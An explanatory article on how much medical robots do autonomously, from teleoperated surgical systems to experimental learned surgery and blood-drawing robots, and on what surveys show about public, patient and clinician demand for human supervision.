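# Human supervision of medical robots: why the public wants it in surgery and blood sampling, and what a requirement would mean

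## Medical robots and how much they do on their own

A medical robot is a computer-controlled machine that performs or helps with a physical task in patient care, such as milling bone, holding a camera inside the abdomen, drawing blood, or carrying medicines to a ward. The first surgical robot that the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, in 1993, positioned a camera. Some later robots remove tissue without a person operating the controls. In surveys, members of the public tend to want a clinician to oversee medical robots, but what that clinician would do depends heavily on how much the robot does by itself. A surgeon who watches a screen beside a stop button has a quite different job from one who steers every movement, and can fail at it in different ways.

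### The surgeon as operator

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console near the operating table, looks at a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. The machine reproduces those movements at the tips of thin instruments that enter the body through small incisions, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. It can also scale the motion down, so a large hand movement becomes a small one at the tip. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

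A teleoperated robot, such as the da Vinci, is one whose every movement is commanded by a person, usually from a console. The surgeon is the robot's operator. A supervisor is a clinician who oversees a robot without carrying out its movements, so in that sense nobody supervises a da Vinci. If the instrument cuts the wrong thing, the error is the surgeon's unless the robot had a mechanical fault.

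Most "robotic surgery" is remote handling of instruments entirely under the surgeon's control, as Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) point out in *Surgery 4.0*. The phrase can suggest a machine operating alone, which very few hospitals have.

### Six levels of autonomy

The usual scale for describing the range in between comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) and is modeled on the one for self-driving cars. Its autonomy levels, from 0 to 5, grade how much a medical robot does without a person.

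- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the user's commands. The da Vinci belongs here, and so does a prosthetic hand that simply obeys its wearer.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** The person keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the movement. An example is a surgical robot with "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that resist when the surgeon pushes a tool out of a permitted region.
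- **Level 2, task autonomy.** The person starts a specific task and the robot performs it. A surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, the robot sews, and the surgeon watches and intervenes as needed.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The robot works out a strategy, and a person approves it or picks among several. A bone-milling robot that draws up a plan for the individual patient's knee fits this description.
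- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises. Yang and colleagues offer only an analogy, a "robotic resident" who operates under the eye of a senior surgeon.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human. In 2017 they put this "in the realm of science fiction".

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for supervision. At that step, a person goes from operating the robot continuously to supervising it, intervening only to start, approve or stop its actions. Robots at levels 2 and 3 are semi-autonomous, meaning they carry out some steps themselves while a clinician decides on or carries out the others.

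Yang and colleagues also write that at levels 1 to 4 the treating physician is still in control "to a significant extent". That seems to overstate the physician's control at level 3, where by their own definition a surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight. A physician who approved a plan ten minutes ago and is no longer watching closely has rather little control.

### Who does what when a robot cuts a duct

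A single number also doesn't show how a person and a robot divide the work. A 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission on medical equipment with some autonomy, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes autonomy through four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating, executing, monitoring and selecting an option. The levels from 0 to 5 simplify that scheme.

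One step in gallbladder removal, a common operation, illustrates the functions. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, the small tube that connects the gallbladder to the other bile ducts, after clipping it so that the cut ends stay sealed. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of how to evaluate surgical robot software, describes the cut in detail. The left arm pulls on the gallbladder, the right arm moves the scissors between the second and third clips and draws the duct a few millimetres away, and the scissors close.

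Monitoring here means keeping track of the duct, the clips, the instruments and any bleeding. Generating means proposing possible next steps, such as cutting between the two clips, adding another clip, or stopping to clear away more tissue because the anatomy is doubtful. Selecting means choosing one of these. Executing means moving the scissors and closing them. The table shows four ways to divide the work and the level that best fits each.

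| Function | Surgeon steers (level 0) | Surgeon marks the cut (level 2) | Robot proposes, surgeon approves (level 3) | Robot runs the step (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot | Surgeon and robot | Robot, with surgeon watching |
| Generate | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot |
| Execute | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | Robot | Robot | Robot |

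The robot makes the same cut in the third and fourth columns, but in only one of them does a person have to approve that particular cut, on that particular tube, before the scissors close. A patient would care mostly about this difference, because cutting the wrong duct is one of the most feared errors in gallbladder surgery.

Real proposals tend to divide the functions more finely. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, describe a "copilot" for operations through an endoscope. The software would generate motion goals, monitor the tissue and carry out small manoeuvres within safety limits. The surgeon would choose the task and could override the machine at any moment, but the software could make minor choices within limits approved beforehand, so the two would share selection. If each of the four functions can be assigned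 to the person, the robot or both, there are 81 possible arrangements, which a six-point scale has to group into six grades.

### Machines that already carry out a plan

Robots that modify tissue by themselves have been in clinical use for years but have attracted little attention, perhaps because they mostly work on parts of the body that hold still.

The TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot from the American company Think Surgical, is the clearest case of full supervision. Planning software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon validates the plan and registers the bone, matching its real position to the scan. The robot then mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. This arrangement is not typical of robots in knee surgery. According to *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial knee robots constrain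 the saw's path and follow preplanned cuts under continuous surgeon supervision, with little ability to adapt if something changes. The paper's own more adaptive system has so far cut only an artificial knee on a bench, with an average success rate of 86%.

Laser eye surgery follows the same pattern. According to Gumbs and colleagues, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath in a programmed sequence. In stereotactic radiosurgery, which destroys a target inside the skull with focused radiation, clinicians plan the dose and then watch the machine deliver it. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, using software that tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movements and lines up the harvesting tool at the correct angle. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of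 water once the treatment map is complete.

Gumbs and colleagues argue that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", since they sense, decide and act on the heart for years with no clinician in the loop. The argument is thought-provoking, but a pacemaker chooses among a handful of electrical responses, while a surgeon faces many more possibilities. Their claim that medicine accepted these devices without ever calling them autonomous is more convincing.

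### The count of cleared robots

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed nearly 38,000 FDA database records, covering clearances from 2015 to late 2023, and identified 49 distinct surgical robots. They placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3, and none higher. The three at level 3 were the TSolution One, the ARTAS iX and a prostate biopsy robot that proposes where to sample and positions the needle guide. Unlike the robots at lower levels, these three could generate a plan for the individual patient. The AquaBeam also removes tissue by itself, but it is at level 2.

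Their scale starts at 1, so teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci count as level 1, where Yang and colleagues would say 0. The count is also getting old, but the January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still gives 86% at level 1, so published counts appear to stop at the end of 2023. Another review from the same month, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at level 0, but only because it numbers the levels differently.

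At the higher levels of the scale, the disagreement is about substance. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3 because a surgeon reviews the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues put it at level 4 because the machine removes the bone. Lee and colleagues do not include laser eye systems or radiosurgery machines among their level 2 and 3 robots, so the totals also depend on which machines count as surgical robots. If a supervision requirement (a rule that a specified kind of person must oversee a robot in a specified way while it works) applied "from level 4 upward", whether it covered the bone-milling TSolution One would depend on which scale the rule cited.

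Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits the da Vinci well, but it is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

### The research frontier

Soft tissue is much harder for a robot to operate on than bone. It stretches, slides, bleeds and moves with every breath, so a plan drawn up before the operation goes out of date as soon as someone pulls on the tissue.

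The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first system to make substantial progress on this. In a demonstration in pigs published in 2022, it sewed two ends of small bowel together through keyhole incisions. Lu and colleagues count the demonstration among the landmarks of the field and note that the robot could recover from disturbances. An earlier version had stitched soft tissue in living animals more consistently than human surgeons. However, STAR needed a lot of preparation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it relied on tissue markers that show up in near-infrared light, a special endoscope to see them, and a hand-written sequence of stages. A surgeon also supervised it. In Yang and colleagues' level 2 example, which comes from the earlier STAR work, the surgeon indicates where the stitches go, monitors the robot,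 and steps in as needed.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, final version July 2025) describes a robot that uses no markers and no special endoscope. It runs on da Vinci hardware and learned by imitation from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on gallbladders from dead pigs. It uses two models. Every three seconds, the first takes recent camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary English, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns that instruction into roughly two seconds of arm movement. According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the corrections came from people deliberately putting the robot into bad positions while recording the data, with a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, and then showing it how to recover.

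They tested it on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 steps on each one without anyone correcting its movements. It did make mistakes, and in one recorded case the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once before the planning model redirected it to one.

The ZME Science headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* is wrong about both the full operation and the zero help. The robot did the clipping and cutting, which is one part of removing a gallbladder, and it paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the scissors. That is nurse's work and involves no surgical judgement, so Kim and colleagues can fairly claim that the robot operated "without human intervention" in the sense they care about.

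A larger limitation is that the robot operated on organs outside the body, which do not breathe or bleed, although it coped when the team added red dye to imitate blood. It was also nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Eight successes are also a small sample, since a robot that failed in 31% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Long procedures increase the risk of failure because errors accumulate. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time.

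By September 2026 a machine-learning system had operated on living animals. Yee and colleagues recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, trained their software on 849 of those recordings, and let it control two robot arms to operate on four other rabbits. The software completed the operation in three of them, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. Each stretch of robot control lasted between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before the software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

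In these trials, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control to the robot, stood ready for a takeover (stopping the robot and continuing by hand), and pressed a key to tell the software which phase the operation was in. The software was supposed to identify the phase automatically, but its result matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, and in earlier simulations faulty identification had cut the rate of successful approaches to the tissue from 81% to 25%. Yee and colleagues state that they do not claim full autonomy. In the IEC report's terms, the surgeon kept selection because the robot could not do it reliably.

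Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a learned system cuts or sews soft tissue in a living patient. The thoracic surgery review of January 2026 reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (September 2026), on removing kidney tumours, describes autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robotic assistants for surgeons, all in simulation, on artificial models or on tissue outside the body. Its selection criteria named those same settings, so the absence of patient studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Assistance with the camera may well reach patients first. It made up about 70% of the studies in that review, and *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous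 Surgical Assistance* reports a system that guided the camera through complete soft-tissue operations in vivo, with less workload for the surgeon than when a person held the camera. A badly pointed camera is a nuisance, but the surgeon can see the error at once.

### Blood drawing and ward robots

Some medical robots outside the operating theatre do more on their own than surgical robots. A blood-drawing robot such as the Aletta finds a vein in the arm with infrared light and ultrasound, works out where the needle should go, and inserts it. By the four functions, that is a larger share of the work than a da Vinci ever takes on, though drawing blood is a minor procedure. Ward robots carry medicines and linen, disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, help to lift patients, or bring a distant doctor to the bedside on a screen. Those that bring a doctor on a screen are usually teleoperated, which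 puts them at level 0. Patients can therefore learn little about danger from a robot's autonomy level, and Lee and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where the risk depends on the procedure. Every surgical system described above had at least one surgeon to itself, whereas much of the appeal of blood-drawing and ward robots is that one person might look after several.

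## What the public, patients and clinicians say about supervision

When people are asked about medical robots, most answers favour keeping a clinician involved. This holds for surgery and elderly care, and in Europe, the United States and the Gulf. It is much harder to establish how many people feel this way and what they want the clinician to do, because researchers described different robots to different kinds of people, a fair number of respondents seem to have pictured robots that no hospital owns, and none of the studies used the levels of autonomy from 0 to 5.

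### The 63% and the 88%

*Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*, by Jain and Fosch-Villaronga (2022), is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of supervision. They recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform, told them what autonomous surgical robots are, and analysed 750 questionnaires from people of European nationality. Of the respondents, 63% were comfortable with fully autonomous robots as an alternative to traditional surgery. The figure rose to 88% when the question included some medical supervision.

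The first question already allowed for supervision, so the gap of 25 percentage points can't be read as the share of the public that a supervisor wins over. According to Jain and Fosch-Villaronga, the question covered operations in which surgeons were "either completely uninvolved or only supervised". A respondent who imagined a surgeon beside the table with a stop button could have answered "comfortable" while already counting on supervision. Some of the 63% presumably did, but how many is unknown.

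The second question may not have measured comfort. In the text, the question is whether people *preferred* some supervision, but the graph shows the answers as comfort levels. Someone who would refuse any robot could still prefer a supervised one to an unsupervised one, and so could someone who would be happy with either. Both would count towards the 88%, even though supervision made no difference to their willingness to have the operation.

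The 63% counted as comfortable consists of 41 people who were extremely comfortable, 235 who were moderately comfortable and 196 who were slightly comfortable. Without the last group, the figure drops to 37%. It seems unwise to assume that everyone in that group would consent to an operation.

The sample was also very young: 82% of respondents were under 36, with 382 (over half) aged 16 to 25 and 233 aged 26 to 35. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga suspect that this made the answers more favourable. They may be right, but the relation between age and attitudes varies across studies. Younger people were more comfortable with robotic surgery in one British survey, older people were more likely to think it safe in a survey in the United Arab Emirates, and an American survey found no relation with age.

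The direction of the result is still believable, because the same people gave more favourable answers once supervision came up explicitly. But the 25 points are not a usable estimate of how much difference supervision makes.

### Larger samples, vaguer questions

Jain and Fosch-Villaronga compare their 63% with results from the 2012, 2014 and 2017 editions of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which covered robots and automation. Over that period, people slowly became more comfortable with various kinds of robots but remained unenthusiastic about those that operate on people or look after the elderly. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga see their own result as a sign that attitudes have since become more favourable.

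This comparison is weak evidence that attitudes have warmed, though they may have. The earlier surveys together covered more than 80,000 people and reported their average comfort on a scale out of ten, which can't be converted into a percentage of comfortable people. The question was also different. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with a robot performing a medical operation on them, which they could take to mean anything from a surgeon-controlled da Vinci to a robot working alone.

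*Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?*, an analysis of the 2017 survey, reduces the answers to a yes-or-no variable labelled "trust". Its average is 0.171, which suggests that about 17% of respondents counted as trusting, but that share depends heavily on which answers the analyst counts as trust. People's general attitude to robots was linked to how they felt about a robotic operation, whether or not they had used a robot, and where they lived made no difference.

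The polling company YouGov asked a clearer question. In March 2021 it interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,025 adults in Great Britain about medical services that robots or AI might provide. Of these adults, 37% would accept robot-assisted surgery, in which a surgeon uses robotic instruments, and 34% would accept none of the services.

In one survey, 37% of Britons would accept an operation that a surgeon carries out through a robot. In another, 63% of a mostly young European sample were comfortable with a robot that operates by itself. These figures don't show that the public would prefer to do without the surgeon, because the British respondents picked services from a list, the European respondents rated their comfort, and the two samples have little in common. Percentages from different surveys of this kind shouldn't be compared directly, and comparisons within a single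 survey are much safer.

### Three kinds of robot, with one missing

In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked 1,221 adults in the United States to rate three kinds of technology on the same questions. They ran the survey in October 2020, before ChatGPT's public release. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each participant 25 cents.

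Respondents first read three definitions. A surgeon controls "robotic surgical extenders", which do nothing without the surgeon's input. A "semiautonomous" robot gives the surgeon guidance based on the patient's information, but also does nothing without the surgeon's input. An "autonomous" robot performs tasks without direct interaction with the surgeon. Respondents were clearly more positive about the first two than about the third. People with more education and people who rated their own health highly viewed the autonomous robot more favourably than others did. Having had surgery before made no difference.

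Shen and colleagues use "semiautonomous" for a robot that advises and never moves by itself, which would be level 0 or 1 on the usual scale. The next option up, the autonomous robot, is one that no surgeon interacts with directly. Every machine that raises the question of supervision lies between these two, including the bone-milling robot that works while the surgeon watches. Respondents disliked the autonomous robot, but they weren't asked about a supervised one, so their answers can't show whether they objected to the robot acting by itself, to the surgeon's absence, or to both.

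The scales also had low internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to questions about the same attitude correlate, and values above 0.7 count as good. For overall attitude, the values were between 0.45 and 0.52 for each technology separately. For the questions on physical safety, they were as low as 0.01. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that consistency was lower than they expected. The ranking of the three technologies probably still holds, because the differences are large and the ranking agrees with other studies, but finer conclusions from the same data deserve less confidence.

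### What fifty surgical patients would hand over

Interviews let people say which part of an operation they would let a robot take over. Between April and July 2025, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The interviews were by video call, and most lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Here "semi-autonomous" meant that the robot could make some decisions during the operation and act on them, so these patients were considering a more independent robot than the one called "semi-autonomous" in the American survey.

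Overall, 56% of Wu and colleagues' patients in Nashville were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Patients chose from five grades, and only "quite a bit willing" and "extremely willing" counted as high, so a person who was "somewhat willing" went into the low group. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga's figure of 63% looks similar, but it rests on a less demanding definition, which counted even the mildest favourable answer as comfortable.

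Patients' willingness depended heavily on what the robot would control. The interviewers asked about six parts of the process, including planning the surgery, handling the instruments, and changing course, for example by halting the procedure. The share of patients who were highly willing to let a robot control the instruments is 46% in the paper's abstract and 43% in its results section. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which amounts to only one or two patients. The two figures may rest on different counts of valid answers, since 43% of 50 is not a whole number. Only 14%, or about seven people, were highly willing to let a robot make decisions that could leave the patient with a disability. In the IEC report's terms, patients were much more willing to let a robot execute movements than select a course that might disable someone.

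The patients rated separately how much control they wanted the surgeon and the robot to have. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over all six parts. Yet 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments and, surprisingly, 32% over the consideration of patients' preferences. The surgeon and the robot can't both have most of the control over the same instruments. Some patients may have meant that the robot should do the work while the surgeon keeps the power to take back control. Others may not have compared their two answers.

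All the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot operated. They wanted the surgeon to follow the procedure throughout, respond to changes and step in if necessary. One woman would accept a semi-autonomous robot as long as a human was "making the final decision". Several patients also hoped that robots would bring good surgery to small hospitals, and one had travelled four hours for her own care. These wishes are in tension, because a robot that needs a qualified surgeon in the room would not help a town without one, although it might help a local generalist do a specialist's operation.

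Fifty people is a large sample for long interviews but too small to estimate percentages precisely. Given chance alone, the 56% could reflect a true figure anywhere from roughly 42% to 69% among similar patients. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, all had chosen the same hospital, and the interviewers described several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery before asking their questions. Hearing about the benefits probably made participants somewhat more willing to have the surgery. It is less likely to have made them insist on a surgeon in the room, because it presented the robot favourably.

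### How far away the surgeon may be

A surgeon who operates a robot from a console could in principle sit anywhere with a good enough connection. Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, asked people in the United Kingdom how they would feel about that. They posted a questionnaire on social media between February and May 2021 and kept 216 responses. The sample is lopsided, with 63% of respondents aged 18 to 24 and 36% in the medical profession, but the questions all described the same kind of operation and varied only the surgeon's location.

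| Where the surgeon is | Comfortable | Unsure | Not comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the room | 42.5% | 26.0% | 31.5% |
| Outside the hospital | 24.1% | 25.0% | 50.9% |
| Outside the country | 18.4% | 18.9% | 62.7% |

A surgeon does the operating in all three rows, so the robot's autonomy is the same in each. Distance alone cut the number of comfortable respondents by more than half. This is a problem for any plan to have supervisors watch robots by video from a central office. Those supervisors could see everything a surgeon at the bedside sees, perhaps more, but most of these respondents would probably still object. The largest drop comes between another room and another hospital, where the surgeon can no longer walk over and finish the operation by hand.

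### Who people think is in control

All of these answers depend on what people believe the robot does, and many have it wrong. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates between July and November 2025. It found that 85% had heard of robotic surgery, but only 38% picked the correct description, in which a surgeon sits at a control unit and operates the robot's arms. Some of the other 62% answered "I don't know", so fewer than 62% held a false belief. But the sample was well educated and nearly a third worked in medicine or health care, so the general public would presumably do worse.

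Other studies found the same confusion. In a survey of about 750 people, mostly Americans, that Boys and colleagues published in 2016, 21% thought that surgeon-controlled robots had some autonomous function, according to Shen and colleagues. Several British respondents in Brar and colleagues' study were uneasy about surgery outside human control, though humans always control the robots in question. Eight of the 50 patients in Nashville did not know whether their own operation had involved a robot.

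Some of the apparent demand for supervision may therefore be for something that already exists. Of the respondents in the Emirates, 47% worried that robotic surgery reduces the involvement of human surgical skills. A person with this worry might want a surgeon to watch over the robot, and might be relieved to learn that a surgeon operates the da Vinci.

However, correct information does not seem to remove the reluctance. In the data that Elhadi and colleagues collected, people who understood how the robot works were only slightly more likely than the rest to prefer robot-assisted surgery (35% against 32%), but they were less likely to insist on a traditional surgeon (42% against 55%) and more likely to have no preference. They may have been better informed in general, so this doesn't prove that understanding changed anybody's mind. Brar and colleagues came closer to testing this by having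 people rate their comfort before and after reading a short factual passage. Comfort rose overall by a small but statistically significant amount, and the median stayed at 7 out of 10.

Some people already understand that surgical robots depend on a surgeon. *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (Fumagalli, Moniakis and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 109 visitors to an open day at a neurological centre in southern Switzerland in autumn 2024. Before seeing the robot there, 84.3% thought it could not perform surgery without a surgeon in the operating room, and 79.6% thought it could not make decisions by itself. The visitors were hardly typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend and nearly a quarter worked in health care or social assistance.

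### Opinions after seeing a robot at work

The Swiss visitors then watched a spine surgery robot work on a mannequin. They could talk to the surgeons and the manufacturer's representatives, and operate the robot themselves on a training model. The share who felt reassured by the presence of a robot during surgery rose from 61.3% beforehand to 81.9% afterwards, and the share who would prefer a hospital with such a robot rose from 50.5% to 64.5%.

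Visitors' reassurance by the robot rose by 20 points in one visit, which is a large gain, but Fumagalli and colleagues measured it after visitors had seen the robot alongside several friendly surgeons. No comparison group met the surgeons without the robot or saw the robot on its own. The manufacturer's staff also had an interest in making a good impression, and the demonstration used a mannequin, which cannot bleed. The result shows that attitudes can change quickly when people encounter a real robot, but it doesn't show that familiarity makes them want less supervision.

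### Blood drawing: people who have felt the needle

Patients have tried blood-drawing robots, so the evidence on them goes beyond demonstrations. Population surveys about this procedure are hard to find, so public reluctance can only be judged from general surveys, such as a YouGov poll in which a third of Britons said they would accept no medical service from a robot or AI.

The Dutch patients who met the Aletta showed little of that reluctance. In *Robotic Phlebotomy Trial* (Bristow, 2026), Thijs van Holten, a clinical chemist at St. Antonius Hospital who led a trial of the robot, said that about 90% of people in early interviews were open to having a robot draw their blood. Younger patients were a little more reserved than middle-aged and older ones. Patients had a practical reason to be open to the robot, because staff sick leave had made waiting times in the blood-drawing department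 very long.

According to the trade magazine CLP, the full trial enrolled 1,633 patients at three outpatient departments in the Netherlands. Afterwards, 82% of patients said they would prefer the robot next time or had no preference. This combined figure doesn't show how many wanted the robot, but fewer than one in five preferred a human. About 90% found the robot's blood draw less painful than a manual one or about the same. Van Holten added that the few dissatisfied patients mostly objected to robots replacing people rather than to the procedure itself.

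Other reports on the same robot use an even more generous count. Albert, writing for a magazine for pathologists, gives a patient acceptance rate of 98%, based on data that the manufacturer, Vitestro, presented at a conference. This rate combines the 89% of patients who rated the robot acceptable or very acceptable with the 8% who were neutral, and the remaining point is presumably due to rounding. The better figure to quote is 89%, because the neutral patients did not rate the robot acceptable, even though they did not object to it.

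*Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* is a smaller study, but its design is stronger for comparing people with machines because each of its 154 volunteers had blood drawn both by a robot and by hand. The manual draw hurt more for 90 of them, the robot hurt more for 17, and 47 noticed no difference. Only 108 (70%) were willing to use the robot in future. Since 137 had found the robot no more painful than the manual draw, at least 29 people turned it down, or would not commit to it, for some reason other than pain.

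All of these patients had agreed to try a robot, so the people most opposed to the idea are missing from the results. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* could reach more cautious people because it used a non-functional version of the Aletta that does not pierce the skin, but that also makes it weaker evidence about the real experience. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, warns that acceptance may not last once a needle is involved and the novelty has worn off. The Dutch results partly answer the doubt about the needle. Nobody can yet answer the doubt about novelty, because few patients can have had their blood drawn by a robot often enough to get used to it.

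This evidence has a more basic gap on supervision. The published ratings cover pain, comfort and willingness to return, but not whether patients would have put their arm in the machine with no staff nearby, or with one staff member looking after three machines. Patients could be highly satisfied with a robot in a staffed outpatient department whether or not they would accept it under those conditions.

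### Robots that look after people

The best available evidence of views on robots in patient care comes from discussions that the British government commissioned in December 2018. Ogunshakin, Roberts and Busby (2019), in *BEIS Public Attitudes to Science*, report on 31 people who took part in a week-long online forum and another 31, with little or no internet access, who met in focus groups in Nottingham and Belfast. The participants looked at material on real robots, discussed it, and had time to change their minds. Such discussions show how people reason, but 62 people are too few to estimate how common a view is.

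By the end, participants agreed that it was important to develop robots for the care sector, though their comfort with the idea varied. They liked the thought of robots taking over monotonous tasks so that staff had more time for patients. They worried about lost jobs, the lack of emotional contact and injuries from malfunctions. Participants found fully autonomous robots less acceptable than those that needed some human intervention, because they did not trust robots to work without oversight, especially in the care of vulnerable people.

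The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, complicates that conclusion. Ogunshakin and colleagues cite it as a robot that people were comfortable with and that still required human intervention, but the material given to participants described a machine that cleans while its owner is out. Nobody supervises a Roomba in any useful sense. People were relaxed about it because it can do little harm, and they seem to want less oversight when little can go wrong. The potential severity of a malfunction was one of five influences on acceptance that emerged from the discussions, along with the robot's autonomy, its appearance, its purpose and people's own experience with robots.

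On this reasoning, the public would probably want close supervision of a robot that lifts patients out of bed, because it could drop someone. They would probably want the same for a feeding robot, which could make someone choke and also replaces some human contact. This is an inference, because the online participants rated the acceptability of six robots and neither kind was among them. The six included a therapeutic robot seal, a companion robot and a robot for elderly care, and participants were most at ease with the vacuum cleaner and an industrial robot. The YouGov poll is equally indirect evidence, since it found 23% of Britons willing to receive urgent or intensive care from robots or AI but didn't specify what the machine would do or who would supervise it.

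### What clinicians say

Clinicians understand better than patients who controls a surgical robot, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are much more willing to have robotic surgery themselves. *Robots for surgeons?* compares 86 people who worked or studied in health care with 111 who did not. The health care group had a somewhat more favourable attitude to surgical robots (61 points out of 98, against 56), and the groups differed on perceived risk and on knowledge of the robot. But their average willingness to have an operation in which a surgeon uses a robot was 4.9 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

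The survey in the Emirates found a similar pattern. Health care workers there were more likely to regard robotic surgery as safe, but working in health care was not significantly related to preferring it. In Britain, however, Brar and colleagues found that medical respondents were more comfortable with robotic surgery than the others. Many of the "clinicians" in these samples were students. In *Robots for surgeons?* students made up 51 of the 86, and few of them can have supervised any work in an operating theatre, robotic or otherwise.

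Patients and surgeons differ more clearly over what information patients need. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which patients were more likely than surgeons to consider every type of information about robot-assisted surgery essential to their decision. In their own study, 49 of the 50 patients wanted to know how the robot would be used, 39 wanted to know the kind of control it would have, 37 wanted to know its level of autonomy, and 37 wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. Some compared this information to being told that a trainee will take part in the operation. A surgeon who thinks of the robot as one more instrument may see little reason to discuss its autonomy.

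Van Holten told Bristow that phlebotomists, the staff who draw blood, were fairly positive about the robot but initially asked what it would mean for their role and their future. They became more comfortable once the hospital had explained that the robot would not replace manual blood drawing. He expects them to oversee the robot on some days and draw blood by hand on others, and says that many find the combination engaging. Van Holten is their manager and helped to develop the robot, so the phlebotomists might describe their views differently. Patients see the supervisor as a safeguard, but for phlebotomists supervision is also the work that remains for them on days when the robot draws the blood.

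Doctors who want to buy a robot consider how well it performs. At Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, where staff already succeed at the first needle insertion about 92% of the time, Dr. Retzinger told Albert that the robot would improve on "already pretty good numbers". The comment doesn't address how closely anyone should supervise the robot.

The views of the people who would have to do the supervising are largely missing. These studies don't report how surgeons would want to oversee a robot that cuts by itself, how many machines a phlebotomist thinks one person can safely watch, or whether nurses would accept responsibility for a lifting robot at the other end of the ward. Nor do they report the positions of professional bodies on these points. Lay people have strong expectations of a supervisor, but there is little published evidence on whether clinicians think the job is doable.

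### What hypothetical questions are good for

Almost everyone in these studies was imagining an operation they did not need, performed by a robot they had never seen. Their answers are most useful for ranking options. When the same person rates a surgeon in the next room and a surgeon abroad, most of what is peculiar to that person or to the survey affects both ratings equally. The preferences for having a human in charge of important decisions and for having a surgeon close by both come from such comparisons.

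Surveys are poor at predicting what people will do. Among the respondents in the Emirates, 61% believed that robots are more precise than human surgeons, yet only 33% preferred robot-assisted surgery. Elhadi and colleagues also asked what people would do if robot-assisted surgery were the only treatment available. Only 37% said they would choose it, and 31% said they would still refuse. Refusing is easier for people who don't have the disease, and some would surely change their minds after a diagnosis, though the survey didn't measure how many.

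The questions also let respondents ask for a surgeon in the room without waiting longer for their operation, paying more, or taking that surgeon away from someone else, so they had little reason to say no. A person who wants a surgeon present might feel differently if it meant waiting another four months, or might accept the wait.

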